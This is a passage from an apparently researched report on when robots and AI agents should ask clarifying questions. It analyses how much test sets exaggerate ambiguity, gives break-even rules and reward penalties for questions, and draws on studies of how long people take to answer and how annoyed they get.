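The silent robot was also a reasonable baseline. In a separate test on photographs, giving its vision model the recorded dialogue between two people about each scene raised its accuracy from 50% to 83%, close to PROGrasp's 87%. Most of the difference between the robots therefore came from the information in the dialogue.

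The next table uses the formula to estimate how often each robot would pick up the target at other ambiguity shares.

| Ambiguity share | SilentGrasp | PROGrasp | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 53% | 23 points |
| 60% (as tested) | 33% | 50% | 17 points |
| 20% | 36% | 47% | 11 points |
| 10% | 37% | 46% | 9 points |
| 0% | 37.5% | 45% | 7.5 points |

The gain falls more slowly than in Ask-to-Act because the answers also helped in clear scenes. When 10% of commands are ambiguous, about three quarters of the estimated gain comes from clear scenes. The gain in clear scenes is the less certain part of the measurement, because its 7.5 points represent only three more successes in 40 scenes, with a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If the true gain there were zero, the overall gain would be 2.3 points instead of 9.

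The share of ambiguous scenes also affects comparisons between robots that ask. PROGrasp picked up four more targets than LiteralGrasp, all in ambiguous scenes. Its lead was 4 percentage points in this test, but it would be less than 1 point if one scene in ten were ambiguous.

### Asking when nothing is unclear

PROGrasp always asks, but most robots are supposed to ask only when they need to. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tests methods for deciding when to ask. Its dataset has 1,000 pairs of written kitchen tasks, and the two tasks in a pair can differ by as little as one word. In one pair, the kitchen has a ceramic mug and a glass one. One task tells the robot to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug", and the other says only "a mug".

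Half of the 2,000 tasks are ambiguous by the dataset's definition. In 42% of these, the missing detail is a preference that only the user can settle, such as which mug to use. In the rest, the robot should usually work out the detail from common sense or safety, for instance by choosing a microwave-safe plate. If a robot should ask only about preferences, 21% of all the tasks call for a question.

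The researchers tested KnowNo and two other methods based on conformal prediction, LAP and LofreeCP. LAP also considers whether an action is possible with the objects present. LofreeCP samples several answers from the language model instead of using its internal probabilities. The table shows how often each method asked for clarification and omits combinations that never asked.

| Method and language model | Help rate, clear tasks | Help rate, preference tasks |
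|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, Llama 2 | 58% | 56% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 | 52% | 50% |
| LAP, Llama 3 | 8% | 8% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-3.5 | 34% | 24% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 2 | 100% | 99% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 3 | 75% | 77% |

None of the methods asked noticeably more often when a question was needed, and LofreeCP with GPT-3.5 asked more often when the task was clear. KnowNo never asked with either GPT model. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that these models were overconfident and gave one option a much higher score than the others. When they ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on the kitchen commands of Ren and colleagues, it asked about at least 80% of them. Those commands are shorter and simpler, so how often a method asks on one set of commands may be a poor guide to how often it asks on another.

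AmbiK has no robot and doesn't measure success before and after an answer, but its help rates show what happens to the benefit when a method can't tell clear commands from ambiguous ones. The formula can be expanded to include them:

Overall gain = *s* × (help rate on ambiguous commands) × (gain per needed question) + (1 − *s*) × (help rate on clear commands) × (gain per unneeded question)

Suppose that, among the commands the robot asks about, asking raises success by an average of 60 percentage points on ambiguous commands and lowers it by 5 on clear ones (both numbers are invented). With KnowNo's help rates for Llama 3, the overall gain would be 13.7 points if half of all commands were ambiguous, but only 0.7 points if one in ten were. In both cases, the robot would fail to ask about half of the ambiguous commands. In the second, it would also ask roughly nine unneeded questions for every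 needed one.

*Ambig-DS* (2026) tested agents that analyze data. When instructions encouraged questions, the agents asked about ambiguous and fully specified tasks alike. Many of the unneeded questions were about style or about facts the task already gave. Stricter instructions sharply reduced these questions, but the agents then often chose an interpretation of an ambiguous task without asking.

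### When an unneeded question lowers success

If a robot asks about a clear command and follows the reply, its success depends on the reply instead of its own judgment. Hatori and colleagues' program chose correctly for 94.9% of the instructions it judged clear. If it had asked about those too and the replies had led it to the right object 90% of the time, its accuracy on them would have fallen by about 5 points. PROGrasp's silent version located only 78% of targets in clear scenes, so replies could easily improve on it. As robots get better at recognizing objects, asking about clear commands becomes less useful and more likely to introduce errors.

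An unneeded question can also cause a failure if nobody replies. Of the 11 models in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, Gemini 3.1 Pro most often stopped work on a clear task to ask an unneeded question, and it had the lowest success rate on clear tasks (81.4%). Gemini 3 Flash did so least often and had the highest success rate (94.2%). This link is partly built into the measure, because every unneeded question counted is also a failure. Still, the results show how much success can depend on whether a test lets the agent continue after asking.

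When someone does reply, the question may not harm the result. *EA-Bench* (2026), another test of software agents, describes a purchase in which the model Kimi K3 asked for the delivery address even though the task file gave the confirmed one. The task still passed, so the success rate doesn't reflect unnecessary questions like this one.

Software agents often ask unnecessary questions. Li and colleagues sorted 609 questions from agents operating websites and found that 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated. Another 23% had nothing to do with any requirement, and only 24% concerned something the user had left out.

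### How often people give ambiguous commands

Estimating the benefit for a real user requires knowing how often people's commands are ambiguous. Nishikawa, Aoyama and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to write instructions for a robot arm in *Naming Objects for Vision-and-Language Manipulation* (2023). Each volunteer saw 20 simulated table scenes with six to eight objects and wrote one instruction per scene. The researchers told them to make the target uniquely identifiable.

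An experienced annotator still found 51 of the 300 instructions ambiguous (17%). In 31 cases, the instruction fit several objects, such as "pick up bottle" with more than one bottle on the table. In 24 cases, the volunteer had misdescribed the object, for instance by calling a toy cat a dog. A few instructions had both problems. Under the definition used here, only the 31 instructions that fit several objects (about 10%) are clearly ambiguous.

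Nishikawa and colleagues had the user show the robot an object in advance, name it, and then use that name in the command, instead of having the robot ask questions. Like an answer to a clarifying question, the name tells the robot which object the user means, so the study gives another example of how the share of ambiguous commands affects results.

| Instructions | Success without names | Success with names | Gain |
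|---|---|---|---|
| 51 ambiguous | 31.4% | 62.7% | 31.3 points |
| 249 clear | 62.2% | 71.1% | 8.9 points |
| All 300 | 57.0% | 69.7% | 12.7 points |

Names raised the success rate much more for ambiguous instructions than for clear ones, but 22 of the 38 additional successes came from clear instructions. As with PROGrasp, the extra information helped a robot that often failed to recognize objects even from a good description.

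A larger collection has a similar rate. In *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration* (2023), people built with colored blocks in a virtual world for a minute and then described what they had done. Other people read the descriptions and tried to repeat the steps. They marked 1,056 of 8,136 instructions (13%) as unclear and had to write a question about each. Most questions concerned the color, number or position of the blocks, or which existing blocks to change. One unclear instruction was to destroy three stacked red blocks where there were four.

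Counts of the clarifying questions people ask in conversation give lower figures. Ivanova and colleagues cite estimates that clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person instructs another. But these counts miss ambiguities that people don't ask about. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examined about 100 dialogues from Minecraft, a block-building game. One player could see the target structure and instructed the other, who placed the blocks.

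The dialogues contain 182 clarification questions. The paper reports this as 3.1% of utterances, but it would be 5.4% of the 3,343 utterances listed elsewhere in the paper. The researchers examined 40 expressions with more than one possible referent, such as "this" or "the red end". Only one came near the subject of a later clarification question.

Many of these expressions caused no problems. When a player says "that's perfect", it hardly matters whether "that" means the last block or the whole tower. When the meaning did matter, builders tended to act on a guess and then check by asking something like "like that?". One builder misunderstood which block "the previous one" meant, placed blocks in the wrong position and had to correct them.

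Despite the weak link, builders did ask when an instruction left out a color or a direction. Such an instruction counts as ambiguous in this report because it fits several actions. Madge and colleagues classify builders' questions about such details as questions about the task, separate from questions about unclear references. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes definitions across the field as contradictory. A guess is easy to undo in Minecraft, so people might ask more often before an action that is harder to undo, such as pouring a drink into one of two cups.

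### Test sets built to be ambiguous

Test sets for robots contain far more ambiguity than these collections of human instructions.

| Commands | Ambiguous | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rana and colleagues, tabletop trials | 300 of 400 | 75% |
| *PROGrasp*, physical scenes | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Ren and colleagues, kitchen commands | 170 of 300 | 57% |
| Ivanova and colleagues, kitchen tasks | 1,000 of 2,000 | 50% |
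| Park and colleagues, household commands | 636 of 1,639 | 39% |
| Nishikawa and colleagues, volunteers' instructions | 51 of 300 | 17% |
| *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration*, block building | 1,056 of 8,136 | 13% |

High shares of ambiguous commands are often deliberate. *Integrating Disambiguation and User Preferences into Large Language Models* (2024) used 20 ambiguous commands written by hand and 135 rewordings of them by GPT-4. Clear commands from earlier datasets still outnumbered these, so the study balanced the two groups for training and tested its navigation system on 20 commands of each type.

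If 10% to 17% of commands were ambiguous and asking had no effect on clear ones, the 56-point gain in Ask-to-Act would shrink to between 5.6 and 9.5 points. Even this may be too high, because ambiguous commands from ordinary use can be easier to guess than those designed for a test. Hatori and colleagues' program guessed right on 63.6% of the instructions it judged ambiguous, compared with 33.7% for the robot in Ask-to-Act that asked no questions. People may leave out a detail because one object seems the obvious choice, whereas test designers can make every candidate equally likely.

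On the other hand, household commands could well be more ambiguous than the volunteers' instructions. The volunteers were looking at the objects and trying to be specific, while someone calling from another room may just say "bring the cup". But earlier conversation can make a vague command clear. AmbiK always counts "put the cup on the kitchen table" as ambiguous if there are several cups, even though a person who had just asked for the ceramic cup would mean that one. None of these collections records what people say to a robot in their own home.

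It still makes sense to include many ambiguous commands in a test, because if only 10% were ambiguous, researchers would need 600 scenes to get 60 ambiguous ones. But they need to report results for ambiguous and clear commands separately, not just the average, so that readers can estimate the gain for the mix they expect. The clear group also has to be large, since it makes up most of the estimate when ambiguity is rare. Measuring PROGrasp's gain in clear scenes to within 5 points would have required about 740 clear scenes per robot instead of 40.

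## What a question costs

A success rate doesn't account for the effort of answering a robot's questions. PROGrasp, for example, asked three in every scene, including the 40 clear ones. To judge whether a robot should ask, researchers also need to put a value on the effort each question requires and compare it with the expected benefit of the answer.

### When asking pays

Let *V* be the value of a success to the user, *L* the harm done by a wrong action, and *c* the price of a question, all in the same units. The robot's best guess is right with probability *p*, and its choice after an answer is right with probability *a*, which is below 1 if users make mistakes or the robot misunderstands them. If the robot always carries out its choice, then:

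Value of guessing = *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Value of asking = *aV* − (1 − *a*)*L* − *c*

Subtracting the first from the second gives the break-even rule:

Ask if (*a* − *p*)(*V* + *L*) > *c*

The rule adds *V* and *L* because an answer that turns a wrong action into a right one both gains the success and avoids the harm.

Suppose a delivered cup saves the user 60 seconds and a question takes 10 seconds to answer. The robot is right 80% of the time when it guesses and 95% of the time after an answer. The table gives the value of each choice, in seconds, for three kinds of mistake (the numbers are invented).

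| | Harmless mistake | Ten minutes to put right | An hour to put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 48 | −72 | −672 |
| Ask, then act | 47 | 17 | −133 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asking beats guessing if *p* is below | 78.3% | 93.5% | 94.7% |

When mistakes are harmless, the answer is worth 0.15 × 60, or 9 seconds, slightly less than the time the question takes. If a mistake wastes ten minutes, the same answer is worth 99 seconds. If a mistake wastes an hour, asking is still much better than guessing, but the robot should do neither, because the 5% chance of error that remains after the answer is too high. With five identical cups and no clues, *p* is only 20%, and the robot should ask even if mistakes are harmless.

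Software designers have long had to decide when a program should act, ask or do nothing. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a 1999 email assistant that estimated the probability that a user reading a message wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut then opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing, depending on that probability and the expected benefits and drawbacks of each option. More recently, *Value of Information* (2026) applied the rule to agents that can choose among several questions. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking each question from that question's expected benefit. It then asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

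The rule also shows when to stop asking. In the harmless case above, each further question has to raise the robot's accuracy by more than 16.7 percentage points (10/60). In the ten-minute case, 1.5 points are enough. But looking only one question ahead can be misleading, since two answers together may justify a change of plan that neither would justify alone.

An answer can also reduce a robot's uncertainty without improving what it does. If a user would be happy with either of two sodas, asking which one they prefer cannot make the delivery more successful. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built their system, REVOIR, around this distinction. A language model lists what the user might want and weights each possibility. It then simulates the user's answers to a question, chooses an action after each answer, and estimates how much better those actions would be than acting now. REVOIR asks only if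 the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking.

In household planning tasks where users had preferences they hadn't stated, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions. REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about 6% better than an agent that always asked.

REVOIR can also take into account that users may correct a wrong action. Suppose noticing and correcting a mistake costs the user *k*, and the robot always succeeds afterwards. Then the value of guessing becomes *V* − (1 − *p*)*k*, and the rule becomes:

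Ask if (*a* − *p*)*k* > *c*

If sending back the wrong cup takes 30 seconds, the answer in the example is worth 4.5 seconds, so the robot should guess. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed corrections in a version of their question-answering test, asking first often had no benefit over answering and being corrected. A robot can rely on corrections only for actions that someone can undo, not for ones like putting a metal bowl in a microwave.

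### A fixed price for every question

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DialFRED*, trained a simulated household robot to balance success against questions. The robot received short instructions such as "Open the microwave" and could ask where an object was, what it looked like or which way to turn. A program with access to the simulator's state answered. Human questions provided the first examples for the component that decides what to ask, and reinforcement learning then refined it with this reward:

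Reward = 1 × (task completed) − 0.05 × (questions) − 0.1 × (invalid questions) − 0.01 × (steps)

An invalid question is one the program cannot answer, such as a question about an object unrelated to the task. If we ignore steps, a valid question is worth asking when it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Relative to the value of success, this threshold is about eight times the penalty for an extra question in Ask-to-Act.

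The table compares six ways of deciding when to ask. The score in the last column is the success rate in new rooms minus 5 points per question. Gao and colleagues do not report this score, which leaves out the penalties for steps and invalid questions.

| When the robot gets answers | Success, familiar rooms | Success, new rooms | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 25.4% | 18.3% | 0 | 18 |
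| Always, to every valid question | 43.4% | 32.0% | 3.24 | 16 |
| At random | 39.9% | 27.9% | 0.81 | 24 |
| When unsure of its next action | 46.6% | 29.5% | 0.52 | 27 |
| By a learned rule, at the start only | 47.3% | 32.7% | 0.37 | 31 |
| By a learned rule, at any time | 47.8% | 33.6% | 0.71 | 30 |

The new rooms are the fairer test, because the team tuned the learned rule in the familiar ones. Getting every answer raised success there by 13.7 points but took more than three questions per task, so with this penalty per question it scores slightly worse than never asking. Using the learned rule at the start of the task raised success by 14.4 points with about one question for every three tasks. Letting the robot ask later as well almost doubled the number of questions and added 0.9 points, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

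The team also cut the penalty sharply, to 0.002 for each question and 0.01 for an invalid one, and let the robot ask after every step instead of every five. The average rose from 0.71 questions per task to 21.39, but success in new rooms rose only from 33.6% to 34.7%. Even with the smaller penalty, the extra questions took away about 4 points of reward there, while the higher success rate added only 1.1. In familiar rooms, success rose by 4.1 points, which roughly offset the penalties. The robot had learned to ask as often as was worthwhile in the rooms where it trained, which was too often in new ones.

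The learned rule adapted when answers became less reliable. When the program ignored half of the questions about location, the retrained robot asked 28% fewer of them and 81% more about direction, and success fell by only 1.4 points. Few of the robot's questions helped to tell similar objects apart. In the main test, 65% were about location, 21% about direction and 14% about appearance, so much of the benefit probably came from being told where to go.

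In *CAVEN*, an agent navigating toward a sound loses more reward with each request for directions, and loses extra if it asks again soon after the last one. Requests and wrong guesses about the route share a limit of three, but a correct guess that the program confirms is free. When the researchers penalized correct guesses as much as wrong ones, success with unfamiliar sounds fell from 42.0% to 32.1%. Making useful questions free apparently taught the agent to predict better routes, so a penalty used in training can affect more than how often an agent asks.

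In ResponsibleRobotBench, a call for help carries the same penalty as failing to complete the task safely, so asking can never improve the score, even when it turns certain failure into certain success.

### Different prices for different questions

A robot searching a building can ask for much more than the meaning of a command. If it keeps asking which way to go, it can succeed with little navigation of its own. Zhao and colleagues therefore charge more for questions whose answers usually give away more. Their prices apply to a score called the Weighted Success Rate:

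Score for an episode = *S* × exp(−total price of the questions)

*S* is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails. The table shows the penalty for each kind of question, the fraction of a success the robot loses by asking it once, and the relative increase in success rate needed to offset asking it in every episode.

| Question about | Price | Share of a success lost | Relative rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
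| The target's appearance | 0.182 | 17% | 20% |
| The room or region | 0.162 | 15% | 18% |
| The direction or route | 0.240 | 21% | 27% |
| Whether a visible object is the target | 0.103 | 10% | 11% |

Asking one question of each kind halves the score. Because the discount multiplies the success rate, a weak robot needs a smaller gain in success to offset it than a strong one does. For a robot that succeeds 20% of the time, a question about appearance improves the score if it raises success above 24%. The same question always lowers the score of a robot that already succeeds 85% of the time, because even perfect success would score only 83%.

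The score also has no extra penalty for wrong actions, so stopping at the wrong laptop counts the same as finding none. A failed episode scores zero no matter how many questions the robot asked.

The cost assigned to each kind of question is based on 18,385 route instructions, dialogues and object descriptions from five existing datasets. A language model, Qwen3.5-4B, marked the clues in each text, rated their importance and judged how far they would narrow a search. The team combined these ratings, averaged them for each kind of question and rescaled the results. The costs therefore estimate how much an answer helps and don't account for the user's time or patience.

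### Fewer questions, similar success

Zhao and colleagues tested agents in 500 simulated episodes with commands such as "Find a laptop". Their own agent, TANDEM, uses a language model to choose directions and questions, and keeps a written record of places seen and answers received. Before each decision, it is also given the relative prices and told how many of its ten questions remain. In the main results, an episode counted as a success if the agent ended within 1.5 metres of the target.

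TANDEM succeeded in 35.3% of episodes when it could ask questions and in 20.0% when it could not. It asked an average of 3.57 questions per episode. The 15.3-point gain is hard to attribute to clarification, because the agent that could not ask questions received a full description of the target at the start. Two thirds of TANDEM's questions were requests for directions or for confirmation of an object in view, and only 0.22 per episode were about appearance. Zhao and colleagues say route guidance was central to the gain.

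TANDEM asked an average of 2.32 questions in easy episodes and 5.33 in hard ones, mostly because it had to check more look-alikes. Its confirmation questions rose from 0.05 to 2.60 per episode. A limit on questions that suits easy episodes could therefore stop the robot from checking candidates in hard ones, which have the most candidates to check.

The team also adapted four earlier agents and ran each one twice, first letting it ask questions freely and then applying TANDEM's rules for asking. COIN comes from Taioli and colleagues, and the other three are navigators based on language models. The table shows the results with free asking first and those under TANDEM's rules second.

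| Agent | Success | Questions | Weighted Success Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 26.7% → 26.0% | 8.25 → 3.44 | 6.4 → 15.9 |
| MapGPT | 15.9% → 16.5% | 8.87 → 3.28 | 3.6 → 10.2 |
| NavGPT | 14.8% → 14.3% | 9.02 → 3.21 | 3.1 → 8.9 |
| COIN | 18.6% → 13.0% | 9.06 → 2.61 | 3.7 → 9.2 |

GTA asked nearly five fewer questions per episode with almost no change in success. Questions about appearance fell the most proportionally, by 86%, from 1.73 to 0.24 per episode. A target's appearance doesn't change during a search, so many of the earlier questions were probably repeats, which the new rules discouraged by keeping past answers visible to the agent.

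COIN is the exception. It had asked for directions 3.58 times per episode, but under the new rules it never asked for them, and its success rate fell by almost a third. Its weighted score still more than doubled. A user who mainly wants the laptop found would prefer the version that asked for directions, despite its lower score.

The choice of language model also affects how many questions a user has to answer per success. With GPT-5.4, TANDEM asked 3.69 questions per episode and succeeded in 41.6% of episodes, which works out to about nine questions per success. With InternVL3.5-4B, the weakest model tested, it asked slightly fewer questions per episode but about 18 per success.

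### Checking the weighted scores

An agent that asks no questions has a total question penalty of zero, and exp(0) is 1, so its Weighted Success Rate should equal its success rate. The published weighted scores are lower. TANDEM without questions has a success rate of 20.0% and a weighted score of 14.2.

One possible explanation is that the team penalized this agent for the description it received at the start. If the description counts as one answer about appearance and one about the room, the penalty is 0.182 + 0.162 = 0.344, and the agent keeps 70.9% of the credit for each success. The table shows results with this penalty for both agents that asked no questions, at two success distances.

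| Agent without questions | Success | Published score | Score with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory, 1.5 metres | 20.0% | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| With memory, 3 metres | 49.2% | 34.2 | 34.9 |
| Without memory, 1.5 metres | 14.0% | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Without memory, 3 metres | 34.2% | 23.8 | 24.2 |

The penalty reproduces all four scores to within 0.7 points, but this explanation is only an inference. Zhao and colleagues mention no such penalty, and they repeat in their appendix that the score equals the ordinary success rate when an agent asks nothing.

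The penalty changes which agent scores higher at 3 metres. In the published scores, the agent that asks does better at both distances, by 21.4 to 14.2 at 1.5 metres and 40.8 to 34.2 at 3 metres. Applying the formula as written leaves it only narrowly ahead at 1.5 metres, by 21.4 to 20.0, and behind at 3 metres, by 40.8 to 49.2.

TANDEM's questions reduce its score by about 39% at both 1.5 and 3 metres, so it outscores the silent agent only if its success rate is more than 1.6 times as high. It was 1.77 times as high at 1.5 metres (35.3% against 20.0%), but only 1.35 times as high at 3 metres (66.5% against 49.2%). Questions seem to have helped more with getting close to the right object than with reaching its surroundings.

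Penalizing the description is reasonable, since a person has to provide it. A user who says "the black office chair in the study" makes about as much effort as one who says "the chair" and then answers two questions. But the description might be a smaller burden than two interruptions, or a greater one if the robot would have needed only one of the details. A comparison that includes this penalty should state it in the formula and also show the result without it.

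### How long people take to answer

To base a question's penalty on the user's effort, one would start with measured answering times. In the first online study by Kwon and colleagues, people took 3.4 times as long to answer open-ended questions as yes-or-no questions. Zhao and colleagues' penalties follow the same order, if a confirmation needs only a yes or no and a question about appearance needs a description. But their penalty for the question about appearance is only 1.8 times the penalty for the confirmation.

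People take longer to answer when they are busy. In the second study, participants could do other work while they waited for the robot's yes-or-no questions. The median response took 5.3 seconds when the questions came together and 6.3 seconds when they came about a minute apart, roughly twice as long as in the first study.

*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) found similar times in online product search, with a median of 5.0 seconds per question and an average of 7.1. People answered a median of seven questions per product, and about half said they would be willing to answer six to ten. GTA's 8.25 questions per episode fall within that range, but the range may not apply to robots, because these participants had sat down to answer questions, while a robot may interrupt someone who is cooking.

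If a typical question takes five seconds, each penalty per question implies how much of the user's time a success is worth. For example, a penalty of 5% of a success implies that a success is worth 100 seconds.

| Question | Price as share of a success | Implied value of a success |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-to-Act, over budget | 0.6% | 14 minutes |
| Gao and colleagues, any valid question | 5% | 100 seconds |
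| Zhao and colleagues, confirmation | 10% | 51 seconds |
| Zhao and colleagues, appearance | 17% | 30 seconds |
| Zhao and colleagues, direction | 21% | 23 seconds |

Finding a laptop in a large building could easily take a person more than a minute, so the penalties Zhao and colleagues set for asking a question look high if they cover only the time needed to answer. The Ask-to-Act penalty looks low for fetching a cup, unless bringing the wrong cup does real harm.

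If each question takes the same five seconds and mistakes are harmless, TANDEM's 3.57 questions are worth asking when a success saves the user at least about two minutes, assuming the questions produced the entire 15.3-point gain in success. For Gao and colleagues' learned rule at the start of the task, the threshold is 13 seconds. With a very low penalty for asking, their robot asked about 21 more questions per task and raised its success rate by 1.1 points, which would be worthwhile only if each success saved the user more than two and a half hours.

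### Annoyance and attention

Besides taking time, a robot's question can burden the person who answers it. *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) measured this burden on people who were already busy. Thirty students each walked to one of several stations while remembering ten words, and a mobile robot brought the pen they needed there. In 15 trials per person, the robot asked about the destination at the start or on the way. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which always brought the right pen whatever the student said, so the experiment measured the burden of answering separately from any benefit.

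The questions hardly affected memory. Students recalled 75.3% of the words in a round without questions and an average of 74.9% to 75.8% when the robot asked, depending on its distance. But they rated the robot less helpful when it asked, often by less than one point on a five-point scale. They found it more distracting when it asked from five metres away or used the open question "What station are you going to?" Yes-or-no questions did not significantly increase distraction, which fits the preference for such questions in Kwon and colleagues' study.

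The exchanges lasted only about five seconds. The round without questions always came first, so tiredness or boredom could explain some of the fall in ratings. Students might also have rated the robot more favorably if their answers had visibly prevented mistakes. Still, measuring only lost time or poorer work would have missed the effect on how people saw the robot.

Timing also affects how annoying questions are, and people differ on when they want to be asked. In *EgoAsk* (2026), a system that learns about a person's belongings as they tidy up, one participant found chatting during the work "quite pleasant", while another called the many detailed questions "a bit disruptive". A third had already moved on to other objects while the system was still asking about the first. Some preferred to answer afterwards, and one wanted a way to pause the questions when busy. These questions could wait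 because they were meant to teach the robot for later, but a question about which cup to bring has to come before the robot acts.

People may also check the result less closely after answering questions. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered a language model's clarifying questions before reading its response spent 23% less time reviewing it than people who answered none, and the reduction was similar whether or not the response contained an error. The time saved could offset some of the time spent answering. But if people also watch a robot less closely after answering its questions, they may be slower to stop it when it reaches for the wrong object.
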